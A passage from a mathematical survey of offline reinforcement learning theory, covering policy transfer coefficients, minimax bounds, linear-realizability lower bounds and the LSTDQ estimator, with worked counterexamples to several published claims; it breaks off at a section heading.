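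Either bound can be very loose. The left inequality does not account for cancellation, and the right one, when κ is a density ratio, does not account for which errors g can occur in F. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) makes the same criticism of density ratios.

For linear classes, the best C at ρ = 1 is (φ^π)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ^π, where φ^π is the average feature vector under π and Σ is the average of φφᵀ under the data. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the multi-step version of this quantity as the tightest known coverage parameter for estimating a return with linear functions. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a bound on it as essentially the weakest coverage assumption in the literature.

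The exponent ρ adds nothing for a linear class that allows all small changes to the weights of f*. If g is a possible error, so is sg for any small number s. Replacing g with sg multiplies the left side of the transfer condition by s^(2ρ) and the right side by s², so an exponent below 1 fails as s goes to zero, unless the average error is always zero. If φ^π lies outside the span of the features in the data, some error is zero on the data but changes the estimated value of π, so no exponent works. Exponents above 1 can therefore help only with other kinds of classes.

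One older measure has a feature that the new one lacks. In 2023, Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced data diversity, the smallest C for which

(E_π[g])² ≤ C · E_μ[g²] + ε

holds for every difference g between two functions in F. Apart from its use of all pairs, the case ε = 0 is the policy transfer factor at ρ = 1. The slack ε matters for rare events, such as the missing one-in-a-million state in the modified two-step process. If F contains every function and the data lack the comparator's action in one context in a million, no pair (ρ, C) is valid. But a function that is wrong only there has an average error of at most 10⁻⁶ under the comparator, and a slack of about 10⁻¹² is enough to accommodate it. The cost is √ε, or about a millionth of a unit of reward. Nguyen-Tang and Arora write in their 2024 abstract that the new measure strictly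 subsumes all previous ones. That is too strong once the older measure includes slack.

### Half-spaces and disjoint spheres

Nguyen-Tang and Arora illustrate the definition with an example adapted from Hanneke and Kpotufe. There is one context, and the actions are points in d-dimensional space. Each function in F assigns a reward of 1 to one side of a plane through the origin and 0 to the other side. Each policy draws its action uniformly from a sphere centred on the origin. If the data come from a sphere of radius 1 and the target policy uses a sphere of radius 2, the records contain none of the target policy's actions, and concentrability is infinite.

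Every plane through the origin cuts every such sphere in half. Each policy therefore has value 1/2 whichever function is true, so E_π[f* − f] is zero and the transfer condition holds for every positive exponent, however small. The bound on the loss becomes zero, which is correct because all the policies are equally good.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's exponent is 1 in this example. Two half-spaces disagree on a fraction of the sphere equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, whatever the radius, so the mean squared errors on the two spheres are equal. The exponent correctly describes the task of learning the reward function, which takes on the order of d/ε records for a mean squared error of ε, but it is the wrong description of a decision in which every option is equally good.

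The example is a stronger test if it includes a decision. Let the comparator always take the action at distance 2 from the origin, perpendicular to the true plane and on its rewarding side. A function in F assigns 0 to this action only if its own rewarding direction is at least 90 degrees away from the true one, and any such function is wrong on at least half of the unit sphere. So C = 2 works with every positive exponent. Once the data rule out functions that are wrong on at least half of the sphere, the learner can identify a good action at a distance where it has no records, even though concentrability is still infinite.

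### Thresholds with thinning data

The other example is meant to show that data diversity can be infinite even when a finite exponent exists. The actions are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the function f_t assigns a reward of 1 to actions at or above the threshold t and 0 to the rest. The true threshold is 0, and the target policy draws its action uniformly. Half of the records are spread evenly over the negative actions. The other half have positive actions, with density proportional to a^(2ι−1) for some ι > 0, so very few records are just above zero when ι is large.

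For t > 0, f_t is wrong exactly on the actions between 0 and t. The target policy takes one of these with probability t/2, and they make up a share t^(2ι)/2 of the data. The transfer condition is therefore

(t/2)^(2ρ) ≤ C · t^(2ι)/2.

This can hold as t goes to zero only if ρ ≥ ι. For thresholds below zero, the condition is (|t|/2)^(2ρ) ≤ C · |t|/2, and ρ ≥ 1/2 is enough. The minimal exponent is therefore the larger of ι and 1/2.

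The paper gives 2ι because it raises the average error to the power ρ here instead of 2ρ. The value 2ι is correct for Hanneke and Kpotufe's exponent when ι is at least 1/2, since the mean square of an error that is always 0 or 1 equals its mean. The paper also places data diversity at ρ = 1 in one passage and at ρ = 2 in another. By the definition it belongs at ρ = 1, so data diversity is infinite here exactly when ι is above 1.

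With ι = 2, the pair (2, 1/8) is valid. About one record in 20,000 falls between 0 and 0.1, so with 20,000 records the learner can locate the threshold to within roughly 0.1 and estimate the target policy's value to within 0.05. Halving this error takes 16 times as many records, whereas at ρ = 1 it would take four times as many.

| Measure | Spheres, uniform target | Thresholds, ι = 2 |
|---|---|---|
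| Concentrability | infinite | infinite |
| Factor C at ρ = 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Hanneke–Kpotufe exponent | 1 | 4 |
| Policy transfer exponent | arbitrarily close to 0 | 2 |

But only evaluation is hard in the threshold example. Action 1 has a reward of 1 under every function in F, so a learner who wants a good policy can choose it without looking at the data. The exponent of 2 measures how hard it is to find the value of a mediocre policy, which the learner doesn't need to know to choose a good one.

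### The lower bound

For ρ ≥ 1 and sufficiently many records, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that every learner has an expected loss of at least a constant times

(Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ))

on some problem in which (ρ, C) is valid for the comparator and the functions for each action have pseudo-dimension at most d. Ignoring the constant, Cd/n = 0.001 gives a loss of about 0.03 for ρ = 1 and 0.18 for ρ = 2. To get from 0.18 down to 0.03 at ρ = 2, the learner needs a thousand times as many records.

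The hard problems have d equally likely contexts and two actions. The safe action has a mean reward of 1/2 in every context. The risky action has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε/2 in some contexts and 1/2 − ε/2 in the others, and F contains a function for each of the 2^d ways of assigning the signs. The behaviour policy takes the risky action with probability q = ε^(2ρ−2)/C, which is just enough to satisfy the transfer condition.

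Each context then has about nq/d records of the risky action, and finding its sign takes on the order of 1/ε² of them. So the learner is largely guessing if nqε²/d is below some constant. After substituting for q, this condition becomes that ε^(2ρ) is at most of order Cd/n, and guessing leads to a loss of order ε. The proof sets ε = (Cd/(32n))^(1/(2ρ)) and guarantees a loss of ε/16. With Cd/n = 0.001, this loss is only about 0.0003 for ρ = 1 and 0.005 for ρ = 2, so the formula is more informative about how the loss falls with n than about its size.

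For ρ above 1, the probability q shrinks as the number of records n grows, so the hard problem changes with n. When ρ = 2, C = 1 and Cd/n = 0.001, ε is about 0.075 and q is about 0.0056, so concentrability is about 180. Putting C = 180 into the construction for ρ = 1 gives the same ε. The slow rate at ρ = 2 therefore comes from a sequence of problems whose concentrability grows with n. If any one of these problems is held fixed, a good learner's loss would eventually fall at the ordinary rate of 1/√n or faster.

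This also means that the minimal exponent is uninformative for a finite class. If the data can detect every wrong function that changes the value of π, a large enough C makes every positive exponent valid. The exponent is meaningful only together with C, and the best pair to use may depend on n.

### A pessimistic algorithm

The matching upper bound combines pessimism over a set of functions with Hedge, a standard method for shifting weight gradually towards options that score well. For K actions, the algorithm works as follows:

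1. Keep every function in F whose mean squared error on the records is within a tolerance β of the best fit.
2. Start with the policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
3. Among the functions kept, find the f_t that gives the current policy π_t the lowest average value over the recorded contexts.
4. Multiply the probability of each action a in each context x by e^(η f_t(x, a)), where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.
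5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T rounds and return one of the T policies at random.

The analysis compares π_t with an arbitrary comparator π. With high probability f* is among the functions kept, so f_t can't overestimate π_t on the recorded contexts. According to f_t itself, π may look better than π_t, but Hedge keeps this advantage below 4√(log K/T) on average over the rounds. That leaves the possibility that f_t underestimates π, and here the transfer coefficient comes in. Every function kept has a mean squared error of order Kd log(dn)/n on the data, which the definition converts into an error in the value of π. The recorded contexts are also only a sample, which adds an error of its own. For large T, the loss is at most of order

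√(Kd log(dn)/n) + (C·Kd log(dn)/n)^(1/(2ρ)).

When ρ ≥ 1 and n is large, this bound matches the lower bound except for the logarithm and the number of actions. The algorithm doesn't require ρ, C or the comparator as input. Its bound holds for all comparators at once, and the proof works with any valid pair (ρ, C), so the best of these guarantees applies.

Extra rounds increase the computation but not the statistical error. In earlier analyses of such algorithms, including Nguyen-Tang and Arora's own, this error could grow with T because the proofs bounded the errors for every policy that Hedge might produce in T rounds. In the new proof, a policy affects the calculation only through the averages f(x, π), so it is enough to bound the complexity of these averages over all policies. For finite classes at ρ = 1, this improves the worst-case rate from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/2).

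The search in step 3 is generally intractable, as Nguyen-Tang and Arora acknowledged in the 2023 paper, so the result concerns the number of records and doesn't provide a practical method. The theorem also assumes finitely many actions, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover the sphere and threshold examples, which both have infinitely many.

### Several steps

For Markov decision processes with H steps, Nguyen-Tang and Arora require the transfer condition at each step h and for every pair of functions f_h and g_h in that step's class:

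|E_π[f_h − g_h]|^(2ρ) ≤ C · E_μ[(f_h − g_h)²].

The regression target is now the Bellman update of the learner's own estimate, and that estimate could be any function in the class, so it is no longer enough to compare each function only with the true one.

The condition is stricter than it may look because it must hold for all pairs of functions in F. Suppose there is one step with two actions, both with a true mean reward of 0.5, and the data contain only the first action. F contains the true function and two wrong ones, with values (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6). The data are enough to rule out both wrong functions, and for a policy that mixes the actions equally, the squared Bellman-error ratio of Xie and colleagues is 1. But the two wrong functions differ only on the unseen action, so no pair (ρ, C) is valid. The multi-step coefficient therefore doesn't subsume the Bellman-error ratio, and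 the same example contradicts the 2023 paper's claim that data diversity is never larger than that ratio.

With n trajectories, the bounds are

- lower bound: (H²Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ))
- upper bound: H · (H²C·Kd/n)^(1/(2ρ)), up to logarithms.

Apart from K, they differ by a factor of H. With 20 steps, this is a factor of 20 in the loss, and making up for it takes 400 times as many records at ρ = 1 and 160,000 times as many at ρ = 2. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suggest that algorithms that account for the variance of the returns might close the gap.

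In the problems used to prove the lower bound, only the first action matters. The process starts in one of d states, and the first action leads to a safe or a risky path. The path's mean reward repeats at every step, which multiplies the loss from choosing the wrong path by H. This is the bandit construction again, with no errors that build up from step to step. All policies share the same value function after the first action, which makes realizability and completeness easy to satisfy.

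The proof treats the first reward as if it contained all the information in a trajectory. If the later rewards are drawn independently, they also carry information about the sign of the risky path, and the argument supports only H instead of H² inside the bracket. Moving the randomness from the rewards to the first transition would restore the stated bound. The first action would then lead at random to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives 0, with the risky action's probabilities shifted by ε/2. Each trajectory would reveal only one binary outcome, but the loss from choosing the wrong action would still grow with H.

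### What the matching bounds leave open

Nguyen-Tang and Arora write in their introduction that pseudo-dimension and transfer coefficients "give a tight characterization of offline learnability". They also state that neither has been shown to be necessary. These statements are compatible because the characterization is tight only in the minimax sense, where F and the behaviour policy are chosen along with the environment, and this does not establish necessity for every given pair of F and behaviour policy.

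A bandit with two actions demonstrates the difference. Let F contain two functions. Both assign 0.5 to the second action, while one assigns 0.6 to the first action and the other 0.9. The data contain only the second action. The two functions are indistinguishable on the data but disagree about every policy that ever takes the first action, so no such policy has a valid pair. Yet both functions rank the first action higher, and the learner can choose it with no data at all. A finite transfer coefficient is therefore not pairwise necessary for learning a good policy, even when the comparator is optimal. (Nor is finite pseudo-dimension, since a class can be complicated in ways that never affect which action is best.)

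At least with one step, evaluating a policy π from polynomially many noisy records requires a finite transfer exponent, whatever F and μ are. Suppose a method can estimate the value of π to within ε from A/ε^k records, whichever function in F is true. If f and f′ in F give π values that differ by Δ, the method can tell them apart by taking ε = Δ/3, which uses about A(3/Δ)^k records. With noisy rewards, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/E_μ[(f − f′)²] records, so E_μ[(f − f′)²] must be at least a constant times Δ^k. This is the transfer condition with ρ = k/2. The coefficient measures whether the data determine the value of a policy. Choosing a policy can require much less, because the learner only has to know which actions are better.

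Research on transfer learning offers another illustration of what a worst case can hide. Hanneke and Kpotufe found in 2020 that if a learner has both source and target examples, the best worst-case rate for a given exponent is the one it would get from the more informative sample alone. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove a similar result for a learner that can add m rounds of its own experimentation to the offline records. Its worst-case loss is at least of order

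min{ (Cd/n)^(1/(2ρ)), √(d/m) }.

With d = 10, C = 1 and ρ = 2, about 316 rounds of experimentation are as useful as 10,000 offline records, and using both improves the rate by at most a constant factor. But *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) later showed that for some pairs of source and target distributions, the two samples contain complementary information and together allow much faster rates. Identifying these pairs required replacing the exponent with finer measures.

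The minimax upper and lower bounds don't fully match. The upper bound grows with the number of actions, but the hard problems used to prove the lower bound have only two, so it isn't clear which bound is loose. The lower bound also doesn't cover exponents below 1. In classification, such exponents lead to faster learning, for example when the source data are concentrated near the decision boundary. In a bandit with many contexts, however, the upper bound contains a term of order 1/√n from sampling the contexts, whatever the exponent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open whether any offline algorithm can learn faster when the exponent is below 1.

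Their lower bound also covers only classes with finite pseudo-dimension, while the upper bound extends to richer, nonparametric classes. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, the upper bound gives a loss of order n^(−1/4) at ρ = 1. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift* partly fills this gap by using transfer exponents to prove matching bounds for general nonparametric rewards, but only when the distribution of contexts is what changes between training and use.

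The largest restriction is that, for problems with several steps, the upper bound assumes that F contains the value function of every policy and is closed under every policy's Bellman operator. The hard problems also satisfy both assumptions, so the bounds can't show whether good data could make up for a class without these properties. Amortila and colleagues write that coverage without completeness is poorly understood even for linear functions.

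## Linear value functions when only the true value is in the class

All the multi-step guarantees so far assume some form of Bellman completeness. The simplest setting in which to drop this assumption is a linear class. Here F contains every function φ(s, a)ᵀθ, where φ(s, a) is a vector of d known features and θ is a vector of d weights. The only assumption about F is that it contains the true value function, so Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ* for some unknown θ*. Most work on this case concerns policy evaluation.

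### Data that cover every feature

Linear regression can work without data from every state if the feature vectors in the data vary enough. The usual measure of this variation is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix Σ, the average of φφᵀ over the data. For a unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the mean square of v·φ on the data, and the smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of this quantity over all v. If the feature vectors all lie on one line through the origin, the eigenvalue is zero for every direction perpendicular to that line, and the data contain no information about the weights in those directions.

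If feature vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d. Suppose it equals 1/d and the estimated weights give a root-mean-square error of e on the data. The weight error then has length √d·e, so the estimate is off by at most √d·e at any state-action pair, whether or not the pair occurs in the data. With eight features and e = 0.01, the error is below 0.03 everywhere. In one-step problems, realizability and feature coverage are therefore enough, even if concentrability is infinite.

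### An error that doubles at every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, showed that these two conditions are not enough over many steps. In their construction the value function of every policy is linear, and the smallest eigenvalue is 1/d at every step. Evaluating a policy to within a constant error still takes on the order of (d/2)^H records.

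With d = 8, the process has five states at each step: four ordinary states and a hub. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub and the second leads to the same ordinary state's counterpart at the next step. From the hub, both actions lead to the next step's hub. Each of the eight pairs of an ordinary state and an action has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for the other seven. The hub has the feature vector (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0) for both actions, where the first four positions correspond to the ordinary states' first actions.

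Linearity then makes the hub's value half the sum of the values of those four actions. Each of the four gives no reward and leads to the next hub, so each has the same value as the next hub. Every hub is therefore worth half of four times the next hub's value, or twice as much, and Wang and colleagues choose the hub's own rewards to make this true. At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with a small mean r₀, and the hub gives 2r₀. With ten steps, the first hub is worth 2¹⁰·r₀, or 1,024r₀.

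The process starts in the hub, but the data contain only the ordinary states, with both actions appearing equally often in each. These state-action pairs give no reward before the last step, so the last-step rewards are the only evidence about r₀. Averaging 10,000 of them gives r₀ to within about 0.01. This error doubles at each of the ten steps and reaches 10.24, although the true return is never above 1.

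No other method can avoid this. If r₀ is 0, every policy has a return of 0, and if r₀ is 1/1,024, every policy has a return of 1. Telling these cases apart means telling a fair coin from one with a mean of about 0.001, which takes on the order of a million (1,024²) flips. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion. Least-squares evaluation, which fits the weights one step at a time, backward from the last, is unbiased here, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

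Extrapolating once from the ordinary states to the hub is harmless, and its factor of 2 is within the √8 limit from the one-step calculation. The damage comes from using each extrapolated value as the regression target for the step before.

The theorem extends to policy learning. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the hard process, whose return is 0 or 1. The learner can't choose well without being able to evaluate the process.

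In a second version, the data are admissible, all rewards are deterministic and come at the last step, and the uncertainty is in the transitions. The assumption on the class is weaker because only the target policy's value function has to be linear. The proof gives a bound of order (d/2 − 1)^(H−2), while the theorem states the smaller exponent H/2. Not every policy can be hard to evaluate with admissible data, because the behaviour policy's return is the sum of the average recorded rewards at each step. Che's table contains a positive result for classes that realize every policy's value, but it requires all-policy concentrability and data from whole trajectories.

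Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound for least-squares evaluation. At each step h, let C_h be the smallest number such that, for every v, the mean square of v·φ at the next state-action pair under π is at most C_h times its mean square in that step's data. At the first step, the comparison uses the starting pair. The bound on the squared error contains the product of all the C_h. In the hard example, each C_h is at least d/2. Even if C_h is only 1.2 at each of 50 steps, the product is about 9,000, so the guarantee requires data distributed very closely to the target policy's data.

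They conclude that efficient offline learning is "simply not possible" unless distribution shift is low or the class satisfies conditions much stronger than realizability. This is too strong if it refers to individual problems. The process has only 50 states when H = 10, and a learner with a few records from the hubs could learn r₀ from their rewards. The lower bound is minimax, so it doesn't show that completeness is necessary.

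### Discounted problems and better data

With discounting, the example needs only two states and the negative result is stronger. In Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, state A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with reward ρ each time. The only feature equals γ in A and 1 in B. The value of B is ρ/(1 − γ) and the value of A is γ times that, so the value function is linear for every ρ. If the data contain only transitions from A, the feature covariance is γ², which is 0.81 for γ = 0.9 and close to the maximum of 1. But these data contain no information about ρ, so even infinitely many records don't help.

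Infinite data would be enough in the finite-horizon construction. The last step has no next state, so ordinary regression on the rewards gives its weights, and exact weights at one step determine those at the step before. A discounted problem has no last step to start from. The example therefore casts doubt on the common practice of replacing H with 1/(1 − γ) to translate results between the two settings. Whether the difference is fundamental was left open.

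Both examples become easy with better data, but Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, constructs problems in which no dataset of reasonable size chosen in advance is enough. Someone who knows the family of candidate environments, but not which one is real, picks n state-action pairs. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each pair.

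In one of these families, actions are vectors a with non-negative entries and length at most 1, and each environment has a hidden vector w of length 1. An action's reward is zero unless a·w exceeds γ, which for γ = 0.99 means that a points within about 8 degrees of w. Other actions have value only because they give a chance of another turn. Each environment has a twin with the same transitions, but where the reward near w is also zero. A separate safe action gives 1/2, so the learner has to know which of the two environments it is in. It can find out only if one of the n pairs lies close to w, and in high dimensions w has exponentially many possible locations. With γ = 0.99 and 22 features, Zanette's explicit bound is over 10¹³ pairs.

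If w has d entries, a learner that can experiment needs only d + 1 trials. It uses the transition probabilities of d suitable actions to determine w, then tries w itself.

This comes closer to pairwise necessity than Wang and colleagues' bound, because the feature map is fixed and every small dataset fails in some environment. It rules out a general guarantee based on linear realizability and well-chosen data. It can't be used to judge a particular dataset, which requires a coverage parameter.

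### The LSTDQ estimator

The standard estimator for this setting is LSTDQ, short for least-squares temporal difference learning for Q-functions. Write φ for the feature vector of a recorded pair and φ′ for that of the next state with an action drawn from the target policy π. The Bellman equation says that φᵀθ* equals the expected value of r + γφ′ᵀθ*. Multiplying both sides by φ and averaging over the data gives

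Aθ* = b, with A = Σ − γΣ_cr, Σ_cr = E[φφ′ᵀ] and b = E[φr].

LSTDQ replaces these averages with sample averages and solves the d equations for the weights. The estimated return is φ₀ᵀθ̂, where θ̂ is the solution and φ₀ is the feature vector averaged over initial states and the actions π takes in them.

Regressing the reward directly on φ − γφ′ gives a biased weight because the next state is random, even though this difference predicts the reward on average. Suppose γ = 0.9, the recorded feature is always 1, the next feature is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the reward is always 0.1. The true weight is 1, because 1 = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1. The difference φ − γφ′ is either 1 or −0.8, and regressing 0.1 on it gives a weight of about 0.012. LSTDQ here divides the average reward by the average difference, 0.1 by 0.1, and gets 1.

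Fitted evaluation tries to reach the same solution by repeated regression, replacing θ with Σ⁻¹(b + γΣ_crθ) in each round. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works if all eigenvalues of γΣ⁻¹Σ_cr are below 1 in absolute value, a condition called stability. If any exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error from noisy rewards grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even when the learner knows Σ and Σ_cr exactly. When Σ is invertible, completeness and low distribution shift each imply stability, but stability can hold when either fails.

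LSTDQ only requires Σ and A to be invertible, which is a strictly weaker condition. For example, it finds the true weight in the two-state process with values θ and 2θ, where fitted evaluation diverged in the section on complete classes. With γ = 0.9 and half of the data from each state, A is −0.2, which is nonzero, so LSTDQ's single equation has a unique solution.

### Coverage of the feature dynamics

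A can be invertible and still so close to singular that the estimate is useless. One natural measure is one over the smallest singular value of A, but Amortila and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, object that it changes when all features are multiplied by a constant and that it ignores where the process starts. They propose the feature-dynamics coverage

C = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹.

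The formula comes from the variance of the estimated return. Each record contributes a term φ·ε to the error in the equations, where ε is the difference between r + γQ^π(s′, a′) and Q^π(s, a). This difference averages zero and is at most of order V, the largest possible value. Solving the equations multiplies the error by A⁻¹, and computing the return multiplies it by φ₀ᵀ. The variance of the result is at most of order V²φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀/n. For large enough n, the error is therefore at most of order

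(V/(1 − γ)) √(C log(1/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/√n. How large n has to be can depend on d and on the smallest singular value of A. A second theorem avoids this by computing C from the sample matrices, but its bound grows with d.

The simplest case has one feature. The process starts in a state x with feature 1, moves to a state y with feature k, and stays there. The data contain only transitions from x, and γ = 0.9. Then Σ = 1, Σ_cr = k and A = 1 − 0.9k, so C = 0.01/(1 − 0.9k)². Fitted evaluation multiplies its error by 0.9k in each round. The last column shows the standard coverage parameter for complete linear classes. It uses the average feature under the true occupancy, here 0.1 + 0.9k, instead of the dynamics that the estimator implies.

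| k | A | Factor per round | C | Standard coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.19 |
| 10/9 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1.21 |
| 1.2 | −0.08 | 1.08 | about 1.6 | 1.39 |

The row for k = 10/9 is the impossible two-state example with its features divided by γ. The standard parameter is 1.21 in that row, so the problem would look easy by that measure.

The reward in x equals the value of x minus the discounted value of y, which is θ − 0.9kθ. At k = 10/9 the two terms cancel for every θ, so the reward is always zero and θ cannot be estimated from it. When k is close to 10/9, the terms almost cancel, and a small error in the mean reward produces a large error in θ. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 records determine the mean reward to within about 0.01. The error in θ is then about 0.1 for k = 1, 1 for k = 1.1, and 0.125 for k =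 1.2.

At k = 1.2, repeated backups diverge, but LSTDQ does well. Completeness also fails, for the same reason as in the process with values θ and 2θ. The distribution shift k² is 1.44, which exceeds 1/γ² ≈ 1.23, the limit below which Perdomo and colleagues guarantee that fitted evaluation works. So this problem is easy even though it lacks both completeness and low distribution shift, the two properties that Wang and colleagues considered unavoidable.

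However, the easy solution depends on exact realizability. At k = 1.2, a reward of 1 in x implies θ = −12.5, because the assumed ratio of the values holds only if y has a very low value. If the true values of x and y can each differ from the linear form by up to 0.01, the estimate of θ can be off by 0.24 even with unlimited data. At k = 1.1, it can be off by 1.9. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, which multiplies the misspecification by a factor that grows as A approaches singularity.

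Amortila and colleagues also explain what C measures. Let B = (Σ⁻¹Σ_cr)ᵀ, the matrix that best predicts the next feature vector from the current one, and let v be the discounted average of φ₀, Bφ₀, B²φ₀ and so on, with weights (1 − γ)γ^t. If this average converges, C = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the squared size of v measured against the data. With k = 1.1, the predicted features are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and their discounted average is 10, so C = 100. In the real process, the feature stays at 1.1 after the first step. With k = 1.2, the average diverges and this interpretation no longer holds, but the formula for C still applies.

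The same calculation explains the construction of Wang and colleagues. In their data, every ordinary state's first action leads to the hub, so B maps each of the first four features to the hub's feature vector. B therefore maps the hub's own vector to twice itself, although the real hub leads to an identical hub. After nine transitions, the predicted vector is 512 times too long. Its squared size against the data is 8 × 512², or about two million, which is consistent with the roughly one million records the lower bound requires.

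For complete linear classes, B predicts the next features exactly and C reduces to the standard parameter. When the features only assign each state to a group, C is a mean-square version of aggregated concentrability, a coverage measure that also applies to some nonlinear classes.

### Which estimators need an invertible A

Perdomo and colleagues prove that invertibility is both necessary and sufficient, but only for what they call linear estimators. With unlimited data, the output of such an estimator depends on the data only through Σ, Σ_cr and b. Linear estimators include LSTDQ and fitted evaluation with linear functions.

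Their proof applies to every problem with a singular A and an invertible Σ, not just a specially built one. If A is singular, there is a nonzero vector v with Av = 0. We can keep the transitions the same and add φᵀv − γE[φ′ᵀv] to the expected reward of every state-action pair, where the expectation is over the next state and action. The new value function is still linear, with weights θ* + v. Σ and Σ_cr stay the same, and b changes by Av, which is zero. A linear estimator therefore returns the same answer for both environments and is wrong in at least one.

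Other estimators can tell the two apart if the data contain pairs whose rewards have changed. Take the process with values θ and 2θ, but with one third of the data from state 1 and two thirds from state 2, which makes A zero. The reward is −0.8θ in state 1 and 0.2θ in state 2, so a learner can find θ from the average reward in either state. LSTDQ can't, because it weights each reward by the state's share of the data and its feature, and the weighted rewards cancel: −0.8θ/3 + 2 × 0.2θ × 2/3 = 0. The formal definition of linear estimators also lets them use the overall average reward, which is enough to find θ here, so the theorem holds only if the definition excludes that average. Perdomo and colleagues use the same process to separate LSTDQ from fitted evaluation and state that invertibility holds for every mixture and discount factor, which this case contradicts. Their separation still holds,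 because it needs only one mixture where A is not zero.

Both states are in the data and concentrability is at most 3, but C is infinite. An infinite C therefore means that LSTDQ fails, but not that every algorithm does. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a similar example, where treating the two states separately succeeds. They also cite the two-state example with data only from state A, in which the matrix A is singular and no algorithm works. So the singularity of the matrix alone doesn't determine whether a problem is solvable.

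Even for linear estimators, the condition is necessary only for estimating the whole value function. For example, a process could consist of two copies of the one with states x and y, the first with k = 1 and the second with k = 1.11, each with its own feature and half of the data. If the process always starts in the first copy, C is 2. Perdomo and colleagues measure difficulty by the smallest singular value, and a bound based on it gives 20,000 in the same units because it includes errors in the second copy, which the policy never visits. If k = 10/9 in the second copy, A is singular, but the return from the first copy is as easy to estimate as before.

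Zanette calls the difference between a pair's feature vector and the discounted feature vector of its successor the "effective feature vector". Let x = φ − γE[φ′] be its expected value at a given pair. The expected reward there is x·θ*. With unlimited data and finitely many states, a return can be determined if and only if φ₀ is a linear combination of the vectors x at the pairs in the data. If so, the return is the same combination of the expected rewards at those pairs. Otherwise, some v satisfies x·v = 0 at every pair in the data but φ₀·v ≠ 0. Adding a small multiple of v to θ* then changes the return without changing anything the learner can observe, so no method can determine the return. In the example with A = 0, x is −0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, so the condition holds.

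Determining how many records are needed is harder. If transitions are deterministic, x can be read directly from each record, and the rewards can be regressed on x in the ordinary way. The number of records needed then depends on how well the vectors x cover φ₀, and with noisy rewards and no further restriction on θ*, no method can do much better. The construction of Wang and colleagues is of this type, which is why it can be solved with infinite data but needs exponentially many records.

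If transitions are random, each record gives φ − γφ′ for only one sampled next state, and the regression has the bias that turned a weight of 1 into 0.012. Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would remove this bias. A simulator can supply them, but a fixed dataset from a large state space rarely contains the same pair twice. LSTDQ needs only one next state because it averages against φ, but this averaging also lets informative rewards cancel. For random transitions and a nearly singular A, neither Perdomo and colleagues nor Amortila and colleagues gives a lower bound that covers all algorithms.

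## General value classes when only the true value is in the class

Missing data could explain the failures in the linear setting. In the construction of Wang and colleagues, the data omit the hubs, so concentrability is infinite. In Zanette's families, no data distribution makes concentrability small. Neither result settles Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture that realizability is not enough even with bounded all-policy concentrability. Foster and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2021.

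### A gamble of unknown value

The construction also works with three steps and no discounting. In the start state, a safe action leads to a state W with a reward of 3/8. A risky action leads to one of N intermediate states and from there to an end state, either X with a reward of 1 or Y with a reward of 0. Actions after the first make no difference. The expected return of the risky action is therefore the probability of ending in X, which is 1/4 in environments of type A and 1/2 in environments of type B, so the learner only has to find out which type it faces.

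The problem is hard because some intermediate states are planted and others are not, and the learner doesn't know which. The risky action leads only to planted states, each with equal probability. No policy reaches the unplanted states, but the data include records from them. Unplanted states lead to Y or to a fourth end state, Z. Each possible set of planted states gives a different environment.

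| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Records from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Records from intermediate states that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
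| Records from intermediate states that end in Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One eighth of the records begin in the start state, half in the intermediate states, and three eighths in W, X and Y. Within each part, the records are spread evenly over the states and both actions. No record begins in Z. All-policy concentrability is 16. In type B, for instance, the risky action gives each planted state an occupancy of 4/N, which is 16 times each action's 1/(4N) share of the data in that state.

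Counting end states doesn't distinguish the two types, because the last three rows of the table are the same for both. A single record of the reward in Z would distinguish them, but there is none.

### Why the value class does not help

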